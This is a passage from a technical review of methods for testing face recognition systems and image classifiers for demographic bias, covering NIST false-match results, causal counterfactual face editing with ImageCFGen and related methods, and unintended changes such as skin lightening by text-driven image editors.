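Nine people judged each pair on a five-point scale from 0 ("likely same") to 1 ("likely different"). The team discarded the two highest and two lowest scores, averaged the other five, and counted an average of 0.3 or less as the same person. For example, scores of 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1 give an average of 0.25, so the pair counts as a match even though two people answered "likely different". Changing the limit to 0.2 or 0.4 did not change the overall pattern of results. The team collected 555,000 ratings,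 432,000 of pairs and 123,000 of single images.

### Lower accuracy for Black and East Asian faces

Liang and colleagues tested three publicly available research models. All three made the fewest errors on White faces, but the group with the most errors depended on the model and on what had changed between the two images:

| Variation within the pair | Main differences between groups |
|---|---|
| Pose | All models less accurate on some racial groups; one much worse on Black women |
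| Lighting | Fairly even, except that one model did worse on Black and East Asian women |
| Expression | All models best on White men |
| Age | All models worst on Black men |

Differences between women and men were less consistent. Pose and expression affected the models more than lighting and age did.

The raters could also introduce bias. People are usually better at telling apart faces from their own group, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that the raters came from different parts of the world. If many raters found Black faces hard to distinguish, they might accept an edited face as the same person when its identity had changed. The test would then count a system's correct rejection of the pair as a false non-match. The team found no statistical difference between groups in how similar people judged the pairs. This is reassuring, but the ratings could still be less accurate for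 some groups than for others.

The raters' scores also help with an error that the generator could introduce. Long edits in one direction tend to make faces resemble each other. If the step towards "Black" or "East Asian" were longer than the step towards "White", different people in those groups would look more alike, and the generator would cause the systems to make more false matches. Raters would probably have noticed a strong effect of this kind and rated those pairs of faces as more similar.

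Raters might also have matched faces by their hair, since edited versions of one face have nearly the same hairstyle. The team removed the hair from the images and found similar trends.

They also removed faces that raters found too uncanny, including some of men with hairstyles more typical of women. Such men exist, and Balakrishnan and colleagues had made grids partly to test classifiers on them. Filtering out faces that people think look unreal can therefore remove unusual people along with faulty images, leaving a test set more conventional than the population.

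### Why the two results on race are compatible

Balakrishnan and colleagues found that skin colour had a negligible effect on gender classification, while Liang and colleagues found clear differences by race in face recognition. The difference between the tasks explains much of this. A gender classifier can rely on cues such as beards, makeup and hair length, which it can learn from people of any skin colour. A face recognition system has to tell apart people of the same race and gender, and it may be less able to do so for a group that was rare in its training photographs, even if it recognises the gender of everyone in that group.

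The edits also differed. The grids changed skin colour, as rated on a six-point scale. Liang and colleagues moved faces along directions fitted to a classifier's racial labels, and this can also alter the eyes, nose, jaw and hair. Skin colour alone is unlikely to explain the models' lower accuracy on East Asian faces. Testing the same recognition system with a skin-colour edit and a full race edit would show how much each contributes.

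### NIST's tests on real photographs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests recognition algorithms on large collections of real photographs. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, it compares false matches between groups by pairing high-quality portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Each algorithm uses one threshold for everyone, set to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall.

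The differences are large. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a presentation by a NIST researcher, gives these rates for one algorithm and men aged 20 to 35:

| Both men born in | False matches |
|---|---|
| Poland | About 1 in 24,000 |
| Vietnam | About 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | About 1 in 1,550 |

In Grother's results for a single algorithm, two men from Ghana were about 15 times as likely to produce a false match as two men from Poland. The false match rate for a man from Poland paired with a man from Ghana was around one in a million or lower. Results for other algorithms vary. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) had already found that false positives often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, compared with less than 3 for false negatives. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*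 that the differences persist.

These results support Liang and colleagues' conclusion, because real portraits contain no generator artefacts and each person's identity is on record. The results are still observational, because NIST controls for sex, age, region of birth and image quality but cannot give the same person a different race. NIST attributes false matches mainly to similar facial anatomy and says that having too few people from a group in the training data can cause the gap.

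Even a careful test on real photographs can have confounders. When a system searches a whole database for one face, the chance of a false match rises with the number of similar people in it. In one example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database produced about 200 times as many false positives as searches for East European women. In another example, the factor for West African women was 19. But the database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occur mostly within a group and grow in proportion to its size, adjusting for group size changes the factors to about 60 and 50. Much of the apparent difference between East Asian and West African women would then come from the makeup of the database. NIST warns that these rates do not carry over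 to other databases.

The harm from a false match depends partly on how people use the system, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin without corroborating evidence, relying on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Tests that use NIST's portraits or edited faces don't measure how people act on a doubtful match.

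The edited set is too small to replace NIST's tests. After removing uncanny faces, Liang and colleagues had 35,406 pairs meant to show different people, or about 5,900 for each combination of race and gender. At a false match rate of 1 in 24,000, a group that size would probably contain no false matches. The set can reveal differences between groups at looser thresholds, but not at the strict ones that border controls might use.

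Edited faces are more useful for testing explanations. NIST says that poor photography causes many false non-matches, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin. Lighting and skin colour may vary together in real photographs, but Liang and colleagues applied the same four lighting directions to every face. They found fairly even accuracy across groups for two of the three models. This suggests that those two models handle shadows about equally well across groups, but not that they would handle underexposure. To test that, researchers would have to reduce the exposure of the same faces step by step and ask raters when they, too, can no longer recognise them.

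## Deciding which features should change together: ImageCFGen and causal graphs

Adding lipstick while turning hair blond is an editing mistake, but adding grey hair while making a face older may be correct, because ageing turns hair grey. Human raters can report that two features changed together, but their ratings don't show whether the features should have. To judge that, the tester has to decide which attributes influence which others. ImageCFGen, the editing method of Dash and colleagues, takes these decisions as a graph and uses it to work out what else should change with the chosen attribute.

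### Association, intervention and counterfactual

A structural causal model gives every attribute an equation. If age affects hair, one of the equations is

$$\text{GreyHair} = g(\text{Young}, \varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ stands for everything else that influences this person's hair, such as their genes. The matching graph has an arrow from age to grey hair. The descendants of an attribute are all the attributes that can be reached from it by following arrows. An intervention sets one attribute to a chosen value, ignores its usual causes, and recalculates its descendants. All other attributes keep their values.

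Blond hair in CelebA shows how this differs from simply picking out blond faces. Suppose that sex influences hair colour, for instance because more women dye their hair, and that hair colour does not influence sex. CelebA's counts then give three different answers about who has blond hair:

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What share of the blond people in the photographs are women? | 94% |
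| Intervention | What share would be women if everyone's hair were blond? | 58%, the same as in the whole collection |
| Counterfactual | Would this dark-haired man be a woman if his hair were blond? | No |

Under the same graph, an intervention on sex does affect hair. If everyone in CelebA were a woman, about 24% would be blond, the same rate as among its women now. Because the arrow runs from sex to hair, an edit to sex should sometimes change the hair too, but an edit to hair should leave sex unchanged.

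Dash and colleagues place conditional GANs on the level of association, because these generators learn what photographs with a given label look like. Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *CausalGAN*, point out that the result also depends on how the program chooses the other labels. If it draws them independently, which is equivalent to using a graph with no arrows, a request for blue birds will produce blue eagles as well as blue jays. Setting the sex label to "woman" would likewise leave the moustache label unchanged and produce women with moustaches, whereas with an arrow from sex to moustache, the same change should also remove the moustaches.

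CausalGAN reaches the level of intervention by using two networks. The first generates labels in the order of the causal graph, so it samples sex before moustache. The second, a conditional generator, produces a face that matches those labels. To intervene on the moustache, the program fixes that label and leaves sex as sampled, so both women and men get moustaches, whereas selecting faces with moustaches would have given only men.

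Two further networks check whether the face matches its labels. The Labeler learns from real photographs, and the generator's score rises when the Labeler recognises the intended attributes. The Anti-Labeler learns from generated faces, and the generator's score falls, mainly early in training, when the Anti-Labeler can label those faces too easily. Without this penalty, the generator could produce the same few typical faces whenever the label included glasses.

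Kocaoglu and colleagues prove that an ideal generator trained this way matches the real photographs for every combination of labels. The proof assumes that every combination occurs in the data, but CelebA has practically no women with moustaches. The generator could still draw them, but only if training was kept short. The researchers also have to supply the causal graph. If its arrows are wrong, the faces will still reflect the correlations in the data but will show the wrong effects when someone intervenes on an attribute.

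### ImageCFGen's three steps

CausalGAN draws only new people. ImageCFGen adds an encoder, which lets it edit a given face. To make someone look older, it proceeds as follows:

1. The encoder $E$ takes the photograph $x$ and its attribute labels $a$, and returns a latent code $z$. The code should contain everything about the face that the labels leave out.
2. The program changes the label "young" to "not young" and uses the causal model's equations to update the descendants of age, such as grey hair. The result is a new list of labels, $a_c$.
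3. The generator $G$ draws a face from the old code and the new labels.

In one line, the edited image is

$$x_c = G(E(x, a),\, a_c)$$

These are the three steps by which Kusner and colleagues compute a counterfactual, with a picture as the outcome.

The discriminator receives an image, a code and a list of labels. It learns to distinguish real photographs paired with the encoder's codes from generated images paired with the random codes used to produce them. To make the two kinds of pairs indistinguishable, the encoder and generator must learn to reverse each other. The basic version reconstructed faces poorly, so Dash and colleagues replaced its generator with StyleGAN's and then trained the encoder further to reduce the reconstruction error. The Fréchet inception distance fell from 67.1 to 21.3.

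The causal graph covers only labelled attributes. Training pairs random codes with labels drawn separately, which pushes the encoder to leave out anything that would reveal the labels. As with a Fader Network, an unlabelled feature that tends to appear with blond hair may then change when the "blond" label changes. The causal model cannot prevent this because it has no equation for that feature.

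Dash and colleagues prove that the edited image is a true counterfactual if the graph is correct, the data allow only one set of equations for that graph, and the trained networks match the real process perfectly. Nobody can check these assumptions for photographs of faces. The researchers call the method an early prototype that is unsuitable for deployment.

The researchers could check ImageCFGen on handwritten digits because a computer had set the thickness of the strokes, and thickness affected brightness by a known rule. The forerunner of such methods, Deep Structural Causal Models, was also tested on these digits. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker proposed it in 2020. It draws images with a variational autoencoder and can use reversible equations for the attributes, which let it calculate each $\varepsilon$ from the observed values. The two methods did about equally well: ImageCFGen's typical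 error was larger for thickness (0.41 against 0.25) and smaller for brightness (10.7 against 12.5).

Dash and colleagues found their method clearly better than the older system on CelebA. In their example pictures, the older system changed hair and skin colour only partly and failed to add bangs. But it had never been used on CelebA, so they had to design its networks themselves, and a version tuned by its inventors might have done better.

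### Which edits make a face "attractive"

Dash and colleagues trained a classifier on CelebA's "Attractive" label and tested it on edited versions of 10,000 photographs. They left out any photograph that already had the attribute in question. Let $y_r$ be the classifier's label for the reconstructed face and $y_c$ its label for the edited one, with 1 meaning "attractive". They define the bias as the share of all tested faces that go from "not attractive" to "attractive", $p_{0 \to 1}$, minus the share that go the other way, $p_{1 \to 0}$:

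$$\text{bias} = p_{0 \to 1} - p_{1 \to 0}$$

A score of 1 means the edit always turns "not attractive" into "attractive", and −1 means it always turns "attractive" into "not attractive". Mirrored and brightened versions of the pictures served as controls.

| Change to the picture | Labels that flipped | Share of flips towards "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
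| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.02 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Bangs | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |
| Mirrored | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
| Brightened | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |

The study mistakenly describes most flips for blond hair with pale skin as going to "not attractive". The positive score of 0.073 is possible only if most went to "attractive".

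Pale skin made the classifier more favourable with every hair colour. Subtracting the score for hair alone gives a rough estimate of pale skin's contribution, which was 0.140 with black hair, 0.093 with blond and 0.123 with brown. Brightening the whole picture flipped more labels than any other change, but about equally in both directions, so lighter pixels alone do not explain the result. Changing the "pale" label may still change other features that accompany pale skin in CelebA, such as makeup style or lighting.

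The evidence for bias on hair colour is weaker than the abstract of the version published in 2022 suggests. Dash and colleagues report there that the classifier is biased with respect to both skin and hair colour, but they treat scores above 0.05 as significant, and no hair colour reaches that level without pale skin. The threshold is a minimum effect size, so a score below it can still reflect more than chance. With several thousand photographs, random error in these scores is below 0.01, so the 0.041 for brown hair is probably a real but small response to the edit.

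### What a score near zero can hide

Adding bangs changed the label of about one person in ten. About 5.6% of all faces went from "not attractive" to "attractive" and 5.0% went the other way. These changes nearly cancel out, so the bias is only 0.005, which looks like fairness.

Dash and colleagues argue that a classifier with zero bias is counterfactually fair in the sense of Kusner and colleagues. Their formula does not support this. Adding the cases where both labels are 1 to each side turns it into

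$$\text{bias} = P(y_c = 1) - P(y_r = 1)$$

which is only the change in the overall share of "attractive" labels. Counterfactual fairness requires the label to stay the same for each individual. A classifier that meets this standard has zero bias, but zero bias does not show that it meets the standard. The share of labels that flipped is the better measure.

That share should also be compared with the 7.3% of labels that flipped when faces were mirrored, which should make no difference to their attractiveness. Many faces probably score so close to the cut-off that any small change to the image flips the label. Some of the flips after adding bangs may therefore be due to an unstable classifier and have little to do with hair. Comparing the classifier's scores before and after each edit, instead of its yes-or-no labels, would help separate the two effects.

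It is also easy to read too much into the human evaluation. Dash and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures, a reconstruction and its edited version, and asked which was edited. They report that people were right 50.15% of the time, but elsewhere give an average of 5.15 correct answers out of ten, which would be 51.5%. With 66 participants, neither figure differs meaningfully from guessing.

This is good evidence that the edited faces look no more artificial than the reconstructions, but not that only the intended attribute changed. If an edit had turned the hair blond and also added makeup and a narrower jaw, people might still have been unable to tell which picture was the original. To test for unintended changes, the researchers would have had to ask people what differed between the two pictures.

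The raters also compared the edited face with the reconstruction rather than the original photograph, as does the bias score, and the reconstruction has a large inversion error. Its mean squared error is 0.103, so a typical pixel is off by about 0.32. That is a third of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a sixth if they run from −1 to 1. The 10,000 faces in the test therefore only loosely resemble the people in the photographs. Counting how often the classifier labels a photograph and its reconstruction differently would show how much this matters.

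### Repairing the classifier with the same pairs

Dash and colleagues then used the edited faces to retrain the classifier. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, the classifier now paid a penalty whenever its raw scores for a reconstruction and its edited version differed:

$$\text{label error} + \lambda\,\big(s(x_r) - s(x_c)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the score before the classifier converts it into a probability, and $\lambda$, which they set to 1, controls how much the extra penalty counts.

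| Edit | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|
| Black hair and pale skin | 0.159 | 0.032 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 0.077 | −0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 0.154 | 0.012 |

Accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.6% to 82.3%. The penalty applies to each pair separately, so opposite changes cannot cancel out as they can in the bias score. The score for blond hair with pale skin overshot, and the classifier is now slightly biased against that combination.

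The same generator made the faces for both the repair and the check, so the classifier may have learned to ignore this generator's way of drawing pale skin while still responding to pale skin in photographs. Repeating the check with a second editing method, or comparing the classifier's results on real photographs before and after the repair, would test this. The small loss of accuracy is also less reassuring than it seems, because accuracy here means agreement with annotators who may have preferred pale faces themselves.

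### How grey should an older face be?

In the tests of hair and skin colour, the graph had arrows from each attribute to the image but none between attributes, so editing one attribute did not require updating any others. For age, Dash and colleagues used a graph with arrows from "young" to grey hair, a receding hairline and glasses. Making young faces older gave a bias of −0.136, and making older faces younger gave 0.087.

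These figures include the effects of hair and glasses. Han and colleagues treated the glasses that appeared on faces they had aged as a fault and designed a method to prevent it, while Dash and colleagues included the same change on purpose. Either choice can be right, depending on what is being tested. The glasses belong in the picture if the tester wants to know how the classifier treats people as they usually look when older, but they should stay as they were if the question is whether wrinkles alone lower the score. A causal model can serve either purpose, since the program can also hold a descendant of age, such as glasses, at its old value.

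Choosing the graph also takes judgement. Dash and colleagues did not edit sex because the graph's arrows would have had to encode social conventions. They criticise the graph used for CausalGAN, which has arrows from gender to smiling and to narrow eyes.

Even a correct graph does not determine how often an edit should turn hair grey. Pan and Bareinboim (2024) demonstrate this in *Counterfactual Image Editing* with an invented population in which 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair. Among a hundred young men from this population, eighty do not have grey hair. If all hundred were old, forty would have grey hair, but the data do not determine how many of those forty would come from the eighty.

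| Assumption about the 20 who are already grey | Of the other 80, how many turn grey? |
|---|---|
| All of them stay grey | 20 (25%) |
| Hair colour in old age is unrelated to hair colour in youth | 32 (40%) |
| All of them lose their grey hair | 40 (50%) |

Pan and Bareinboim construct one model that gives 25% and another that gives 40%. Both have the same arrows and fit the same data perfectly. The same arithmetic gives the upper limit of 50%. If the tester does not know the graph either, the answer could be zero, because age and grey hair might share a cause without one affecting the other.

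Grey hair rarely regains its colour with age, so 25% is more plausible. But an editor that redraws hair colour at the rate for old people will give grey hair to 40% of the men without it, and will also remove the grey from 60% of the men who already had it. Suppose that turning grey lowers the share of faces labelled "attractive" by 20 percentage points. Among men without grey hair, greying would then account for between 5 and 10 points of the effect of age, depending on an assumption that no collection of photographs of different people can confirm.

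Features without labels are even less constrained. Suppose half of the young people and half of the old people in the photographs are smiling. The data are consistent with age having no effect on smiling, but also with the possibility that changing any person's age would switch whether they smile. The second possibility is absurd, but a generator that behaved that way would reproduce the photographs just as well. Pan and Bareinboim prove in general that images, labels and a graph together do not determine what the edited image should look like.

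They propose a weaker requirement. The tester lists the features that matter, and the generator's edits must change them at rates within the range that the data and the graph allow. In the invented population, an editor that turned the hair of 30% of the eighty men grey would pass, while one that never changed anyone's hair would fail.

### Edits with only some of the features labelled

*Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) sets three requirements for an edit. The edited attribute must take its new value, features it does not influence must stay exactly as they were, and features it does influence must change at a rate within the permitted range. Editors that follow correlations in latent space tend to change features that should stay fixed, as when ageing a woman makes her look male. Editors designed to preserve everything else fail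 the third requirement, because they never turn an older person's hair grey.

Their method needs labels only for the edited attribute and for a "backdoor set", a group of features that explains every correlation between the attribute and the rest of the picture except those the attribute itself causes. For blond hair, the set would include sex and anything else that influences both hair colour and other visible features. Lipstick can be left unlabelled if the features in the set fully explain why it accompanies blond hair. The method therefore needs far fewer labels, but its result depends on the tester having thought of every feature that belongs in the set.

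To test the theory, Pan and Bareinboim used images of coloured digits with a coloured bar across them. The digit influenced the bar's width but not its colour. They used several models to turn a red 1 into a 7. The colours should have stayed red, and the theory limited how often the bar should thicken to a range nine percentage points wide. Their model, trained without labels for bar width, stayed within that range, as did a causal model trained with all the labels. An ordinary conditional diffusion model changed the colours, and a model built to preserve the rest of the image left the bar unchanged. Both fell outside the range.

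For photographs, they developed BD-CLS-Edit, an algorithm that uses Stable Diffusion, an existing text-to-image model, without retraining it. The algorithm converts the photograph into noise and redraws it, mixing the old description with the new one in proportions it adjusts as it goes. To identify side effects, it compares an edit from sunny to rainy weather with the reverse edit. A side effect, such as a different tree, should change the picture in the same way in both edits, so subtracting one from the other removes it. A real consequence of rain, such as an umbrella, should differ between the two and remain.

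Pan and Bareinboim prove that side effects cancel in this way for a simplified case with yes-or-no features. In their example of a woman in a garden, the edit adds an umbrella and softens the shadows but keeps the woman's age and the scene. Other examples change the season or the setting. These examples show that the method can produce the right kind of change, but not whether features such as umbrellas appear at the right rate. Of the tests here, only the one with digits measures rates, and it used a model trained from scratch, not one extracted from Stable Diffusion.

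### Learning the graph from CelebA's labels

All of these methods require someone to draw the graph. *Facial Counterfactual Generation via Causal Mask-Guided Editing* (Tan, Rajanala and colleagues, 2026) instead infers it from CelebA's labels using an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference. The algorithm tests which attributes remain statistically linked after accounting for others. It draws a plain arrow where it finds a direct influence, and other symbols where the direction is unclear or there may be a hidden common cause.

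A diffusion model then makes a version of the face with the desired attribute, and the program notes which regions changed. It keeps the changes only in regions that belong to direct causes of the attribute, and restores the original everywhere else. To measure side effects, Tan and colleagues counted how many attributes changed per edit and compared the result with two variants of ACE, an earlier diffusion-based editor:

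| Edit | Tan and colleagues | ACE, two variants |
|---|---|---|
| Smile, CelebA | 1.63 | 2.77 and 2.94 |
| Age, CelebA | 1.92 | 2.94 and 3.20 |
| Smile, CelebA-HQ | 1.55 | 1.56 and 1.87 |
| Age, CelebA-HQ | 1.06 | 1.53 and 1.92 |

The count includes the edited attribute itself. If every smile edit on CelebA succeeded, each changed about 0.6 other attributes on average, compared with 1.8 to 1.9 for ACE. This is a clear improvement for smiles, but a count close to 1 may be a bad sign for age edits, since it would mean that hair rarely turned grey as the face aged.

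Tan and colleagues credit the graph for the gain because the count rises to 2.94 without it. But the version without the graph is ACE, which may change a larger part of the face, and any rule that shrank the editable region would probably lower the count. Comparing the method with a mask of the same size over randomly chosen regions would show whether the causal information helps.

Tan and colleagues also use the arrows in an unusual way, editing the regions of an attribute's causes. In a structural causal model, setting an attribute changes its effects and leaves its causes alone. Their learned graph has an arrow from grey hair to "young", the reverse of the one Dash and colleagues drew. This arrow is wrong about ageing but makes sense as a description of the labels, since annotators may have judged people's age partly by their hair. An edit based on it shows what makes a face look old to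 an annotator, which may help explain a classifier trained on those labels, but it does not show how the same person would look in old age.

The arrow is also unstable. When Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 random resamples of the data, grey hair appeared as a cause of "young" in only 28% of them, and high cheekbones appeared as a cause of smiling in 30%. They interpret these figures as a sign of hidden common causes. They also describe the age edit inconsistently, saying in one place that the mask covers the region of a double chin and in another that it leaves that region out.

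The fairness results are mixed. One measure divides the rate of positive predictions in one group by the rate in another, so the ideal value is 1. For age and high cheekbones, it rose from 2.37 with ACE to 2.52, further from the ideal, although Tan and colleagues count the increase as a reduction in bias. But the difference between the two rates shrank from 0.019 to 0.011.

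## Whether text-driven image editors change only what is asked

A text-driven editor edits a photograph according to a written instruction, such as "make the hair blond". The tester does not have to find a latent direction or train a conditional generator, but these editors also change features that the instruction does not mention. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) counted 15 to 32 such changes per 100 instructions when five editors from 2025 altered people's hair.

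### From noise to an edited photograph

Most text-driven editors are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. In training, the program takes a photograph $x_0$ with a caption $c$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ rises, $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the photograph disappears into the noise. A network receives $x_t$, $t$ and $c$ and estimates the noise. Training minimises its error:

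$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats this a few dozen times. The caption influences every step.

Pictures generated separately from captions with "dark hair" and "blond hair" do not make a usable pair. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) points out that composition, lighting and pose change along with the word. In its tests, programs that rate how appealing a picture is seemed to score lighter skin higher on faces generated by the model SDXL. On real photographs, where only the skin pixels changed, this difference almost vanished and slightly reversed.

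An instruction-following editor receives the original photograph as an extra input at every step of generation. The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) names InstructPix2Pix as the first model to learn this kind of editing. In *InstructPix2Pix*, Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) used the language model GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce a large set of examples, each with an instruction and pictures from before and after the edit. The network learned to generate the edited picture from the original picture and the instruction. It needs no inversion and edits a photograph in seconds.

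Newer editors add a model that interprets the picture and the text together. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 (2025), for example, uses a vision-language model to extract what the photograph shows and an image encoder to preserve how it looks. But the editor still generates the whole picture again, so how faithfully it reproduces details that should stay the same, such as the mouth or the background, depends on its training.

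### Which causes of entanglement remain

These editors learn correlations from their training data, as GANs do. If blond hair usually appears with makeup in the training pictures, the network reduces its error by drawing both. Captions also add associations that CelebA's labels lack, such as those between a job title and a gender. If Stable Diffusion added lipstick to the "after" picture in a blond-hair training example, InstructPix2Pix would have learned to add lipstick as part of the instruction.

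*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that correlations in CelebA affect a diffusion model's edits. Its edits to the "male" attribute removed makeup but kept long hair, since CelebA contains some long-haired men. Trying to add facial hair to women left the picture nearly unchanged, while an older method added facial hair that looked unconvincing. The unchanged picture looks better, but a tester could mistake it for evidence that the classifier ignores facial hair.

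The short code is the cause of unwanted changes that diffusion editors reduce most. StyleGAN describes a whole face with 512 numbers, so changing the code can alter the hair and the mouth together. A diffusion editor can copy from the original photograph. The original Stable Diffusion also describes a 512-by-512 picture with 16,384 numbers, arranged in a grid so that each belongs to a particular patch. It can therefore change the hair without changing the numbers for the mouth.

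*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) supports this with a comparison on CelebA. A GAN disturbed the face more than any other method that made the edit successfully, with the worst result for baldness. But FlowEdit, a text-driven method without inversion, hardly ever produced a bald head, scoring 0.039 out of 1. Rare attributes seem to remain difficult to edit even when the rest of the face is preserved.

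Without a short code, it can also be unclear where one attribute ends and another begins. *Omni-Attribute* (2025) tried to transfer Vincent van Gogh's identity to new pictures, and his hairstyle usually transferred too. The paper leaves open whether hairstyle is part of identity.

### A diffusion model with a short code

A Diffusion Autoencoder has a short code like a GAN's, and it has the same problem. This model splits a photograph into a semantic code $z$, for features such as age and expression, and a noise picture that stores fine detail such as skin texture. Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*, used one to edit single muscle movements, such as raising the inner part of the eyebrows. They trained a linear predictor for each movement and used its weights $w$ as the edit direction:

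$$z' = z + s\,w$$

These plain edits changed more than was asked. Raising the inner eyebrows often raised the outer ones too, because people tend to move both together, and some edits added glasses.

Kirchner and colleagues reduced the leaks in two ways. For movements with labels, they also gave the predictor the labels of the other movements, so that it did not have to use those movements as clues. They left out labels for consequences of a movement, such as looking surprised, because including them can create false links. Their expression photographs had no labels for glasses, so they found a glasses direction using CelebA and projected it out, as InterFaceGAN does.

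They had an unusually direct test, because they could compare the results with real photographs of the same person making the intended movement, which nobody can do for hair colour. The plain edits scored 0.813 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Adding the labels raised this to 0.823, and projection raised it to 0.830, both small gains.

They also report that the average correlation between movements fell from 0.16 in real photographs to 0.09 in the generated ones. This does not show how much leakage remained. Each generated face was meant to show exactly one of twelve movements, so one movement's presence rules out the others, and even perfectly clean edits would give correlations of about 0.09 in magnitude.

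### Instructions about jobs and hardship that lightened skin

Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, tested whether editors preserve a person's apparent race, gender and skin tone. They took 84 portraits from FairFace, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups. They wrote 20 editing instructions that didn't mention race, gender or skin tone. Ten were about occupations, such as presenting the person as a senior executive, and ten were about vulnerability, such as presenting the person as a wheelchair user. Three editors with publicly available weights produced 5,040 pictures. Two vision-language models, Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview and GPT-5-mini, scored the pictures from 1 to 5.

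| Editor, all released in 2025 | Instruction mostly or fully carried out | Little or no effect | Apparent race possibly or clearly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 92.0% | 6.2% | 13.4% |
| Step1X-Edit-v1p2 | 74.2% | 21.6% | 8.0% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 93.9% | 3.0% | 9.2% |

Depending on the editor, 62–71% of the edited pictures showed lighter skin than the original. Skin was lighter in 72–75% of the pictures of Indian and Black people, 54% of those of East Asian people and 44% of those of White people. Apparent race changed in 14% of the pictures of Indian people and 1% of those of White people. It changed most often for Indian people with FLUX.2-dev (18.5%) and for Southeast Asian people with Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 (15.8%).

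The 44% for White people suggests that part of the lightening is unrelated to race. An editor that puts someone in an office or a studio may also add brighter light. Pale skin also can't lighten as much, which could account for some of the gap between groups. Neither explains the changes in facial features, which were rare for White people.

The way Seo and colleagues combined the scores exaggerates the lightening. A score of 3 meant no change in skin tone, 4 slightly lighter and 2 slightly darker. When the two models differed by one point, the program averaged their scores and rounded up. A 3 and a 4 therefore counted as lighter, but a 3 and a 2 counted as unchanged. The models were also given each person's labelled race, which may have influenced their scores.

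Thirty people rated a sample of the pictures, with three ratings for each. For the 500 pictures made with the original instructions, their average scores were well below those of the models:

| Editor | Edit success: models | Edit success: people | Lightening above "no change": models | Lightening above "no change": people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 4.63 | 3.86 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Step1X-Edit-v1p2 | 3.90 | 2.97 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
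| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 4.60 | 4.12 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

The models were more lenient than people in judging whether the edit had worked, so they probably missed some failures. They also reported about three times as much lightening as people did. People still saw a significant difference in skin-tone change between racial groups, so the disparity is better supported than the 62–71% figure. The exact size of the disparity is uncertain because there were only twelve portraits per group.

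### Adding a description of the person

Seo and colleagues then added a description of the person's appearance before the instruction, such as "Maintain the person's deep brown skin with warm undertones". With FLUX.2-dev, the race-change score fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people.

These reductions are too large to fit the study's other figures. The lowest possible score is 1, and FLUX.2-dev averaged 1.62 without the description, so the average reduction could be at most 0.62, but the reductions for the seven groups average 0.87. They may come from a subset of pictures in which race had visibly changed, but Seo and colleagues do not mention using one. The human raters also saw less change with the description, so the description probably helps, but it is unclear how much.

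The description also lowered edit success by 0.43 points, so some of the benefit may come from weaker edits, which change less of everything. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) found a similar trade-off between two older editors on CelebA-HQ. UltraEdit-SD (2024) matched the instruction slightly better than InstructPix2Pix (2022) (0.74 against 0.71) but preserved identity slightly less well (0.89 against 0.92).

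In another test, with 50 sentences about occupations, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 produced the stereotypical gender 84% and 86% of the time. This is weak evidence of stereotyping, because most of the sentences use "he" for jobs stereotyped as male and "she" for jobs stereotyped as female. An editor that followed the pronouns would get a similar result.

None of this measures a hair-colour edit. "Make the hair blond" leaves much less to the editor than "Present the person as a senior executive", which lets it choose the clothes, lighting and pose. But blond hair and pale skin appear together in many photographs, so a tester should measure skin colour before and after a blond edit.

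### Six editors change people's hair

Nair and colleagues come closer to what a hair-colour test needs. They used 549 photographs from CelebA and 517 from CelebSET, another celebrity collection, which includes skin-tone labels. They edited each photograph in sessions of four instructions, applying each edit to the result of the previous one. In total, they evaluated about a million pictures.

After every edit, Gemini 2.5 Flash recorded eight features: hair colour, hair type, hairstyle, beard, moustache, glasses, hat and head position. Any unrequested change counted as an overedit. Recording each feature gives more detail than an overall score. In one example, an editor changed the hair colour when the instruction concerned only the hairstyle, and the edit still scored 0.8 out of 1 on a common measure.

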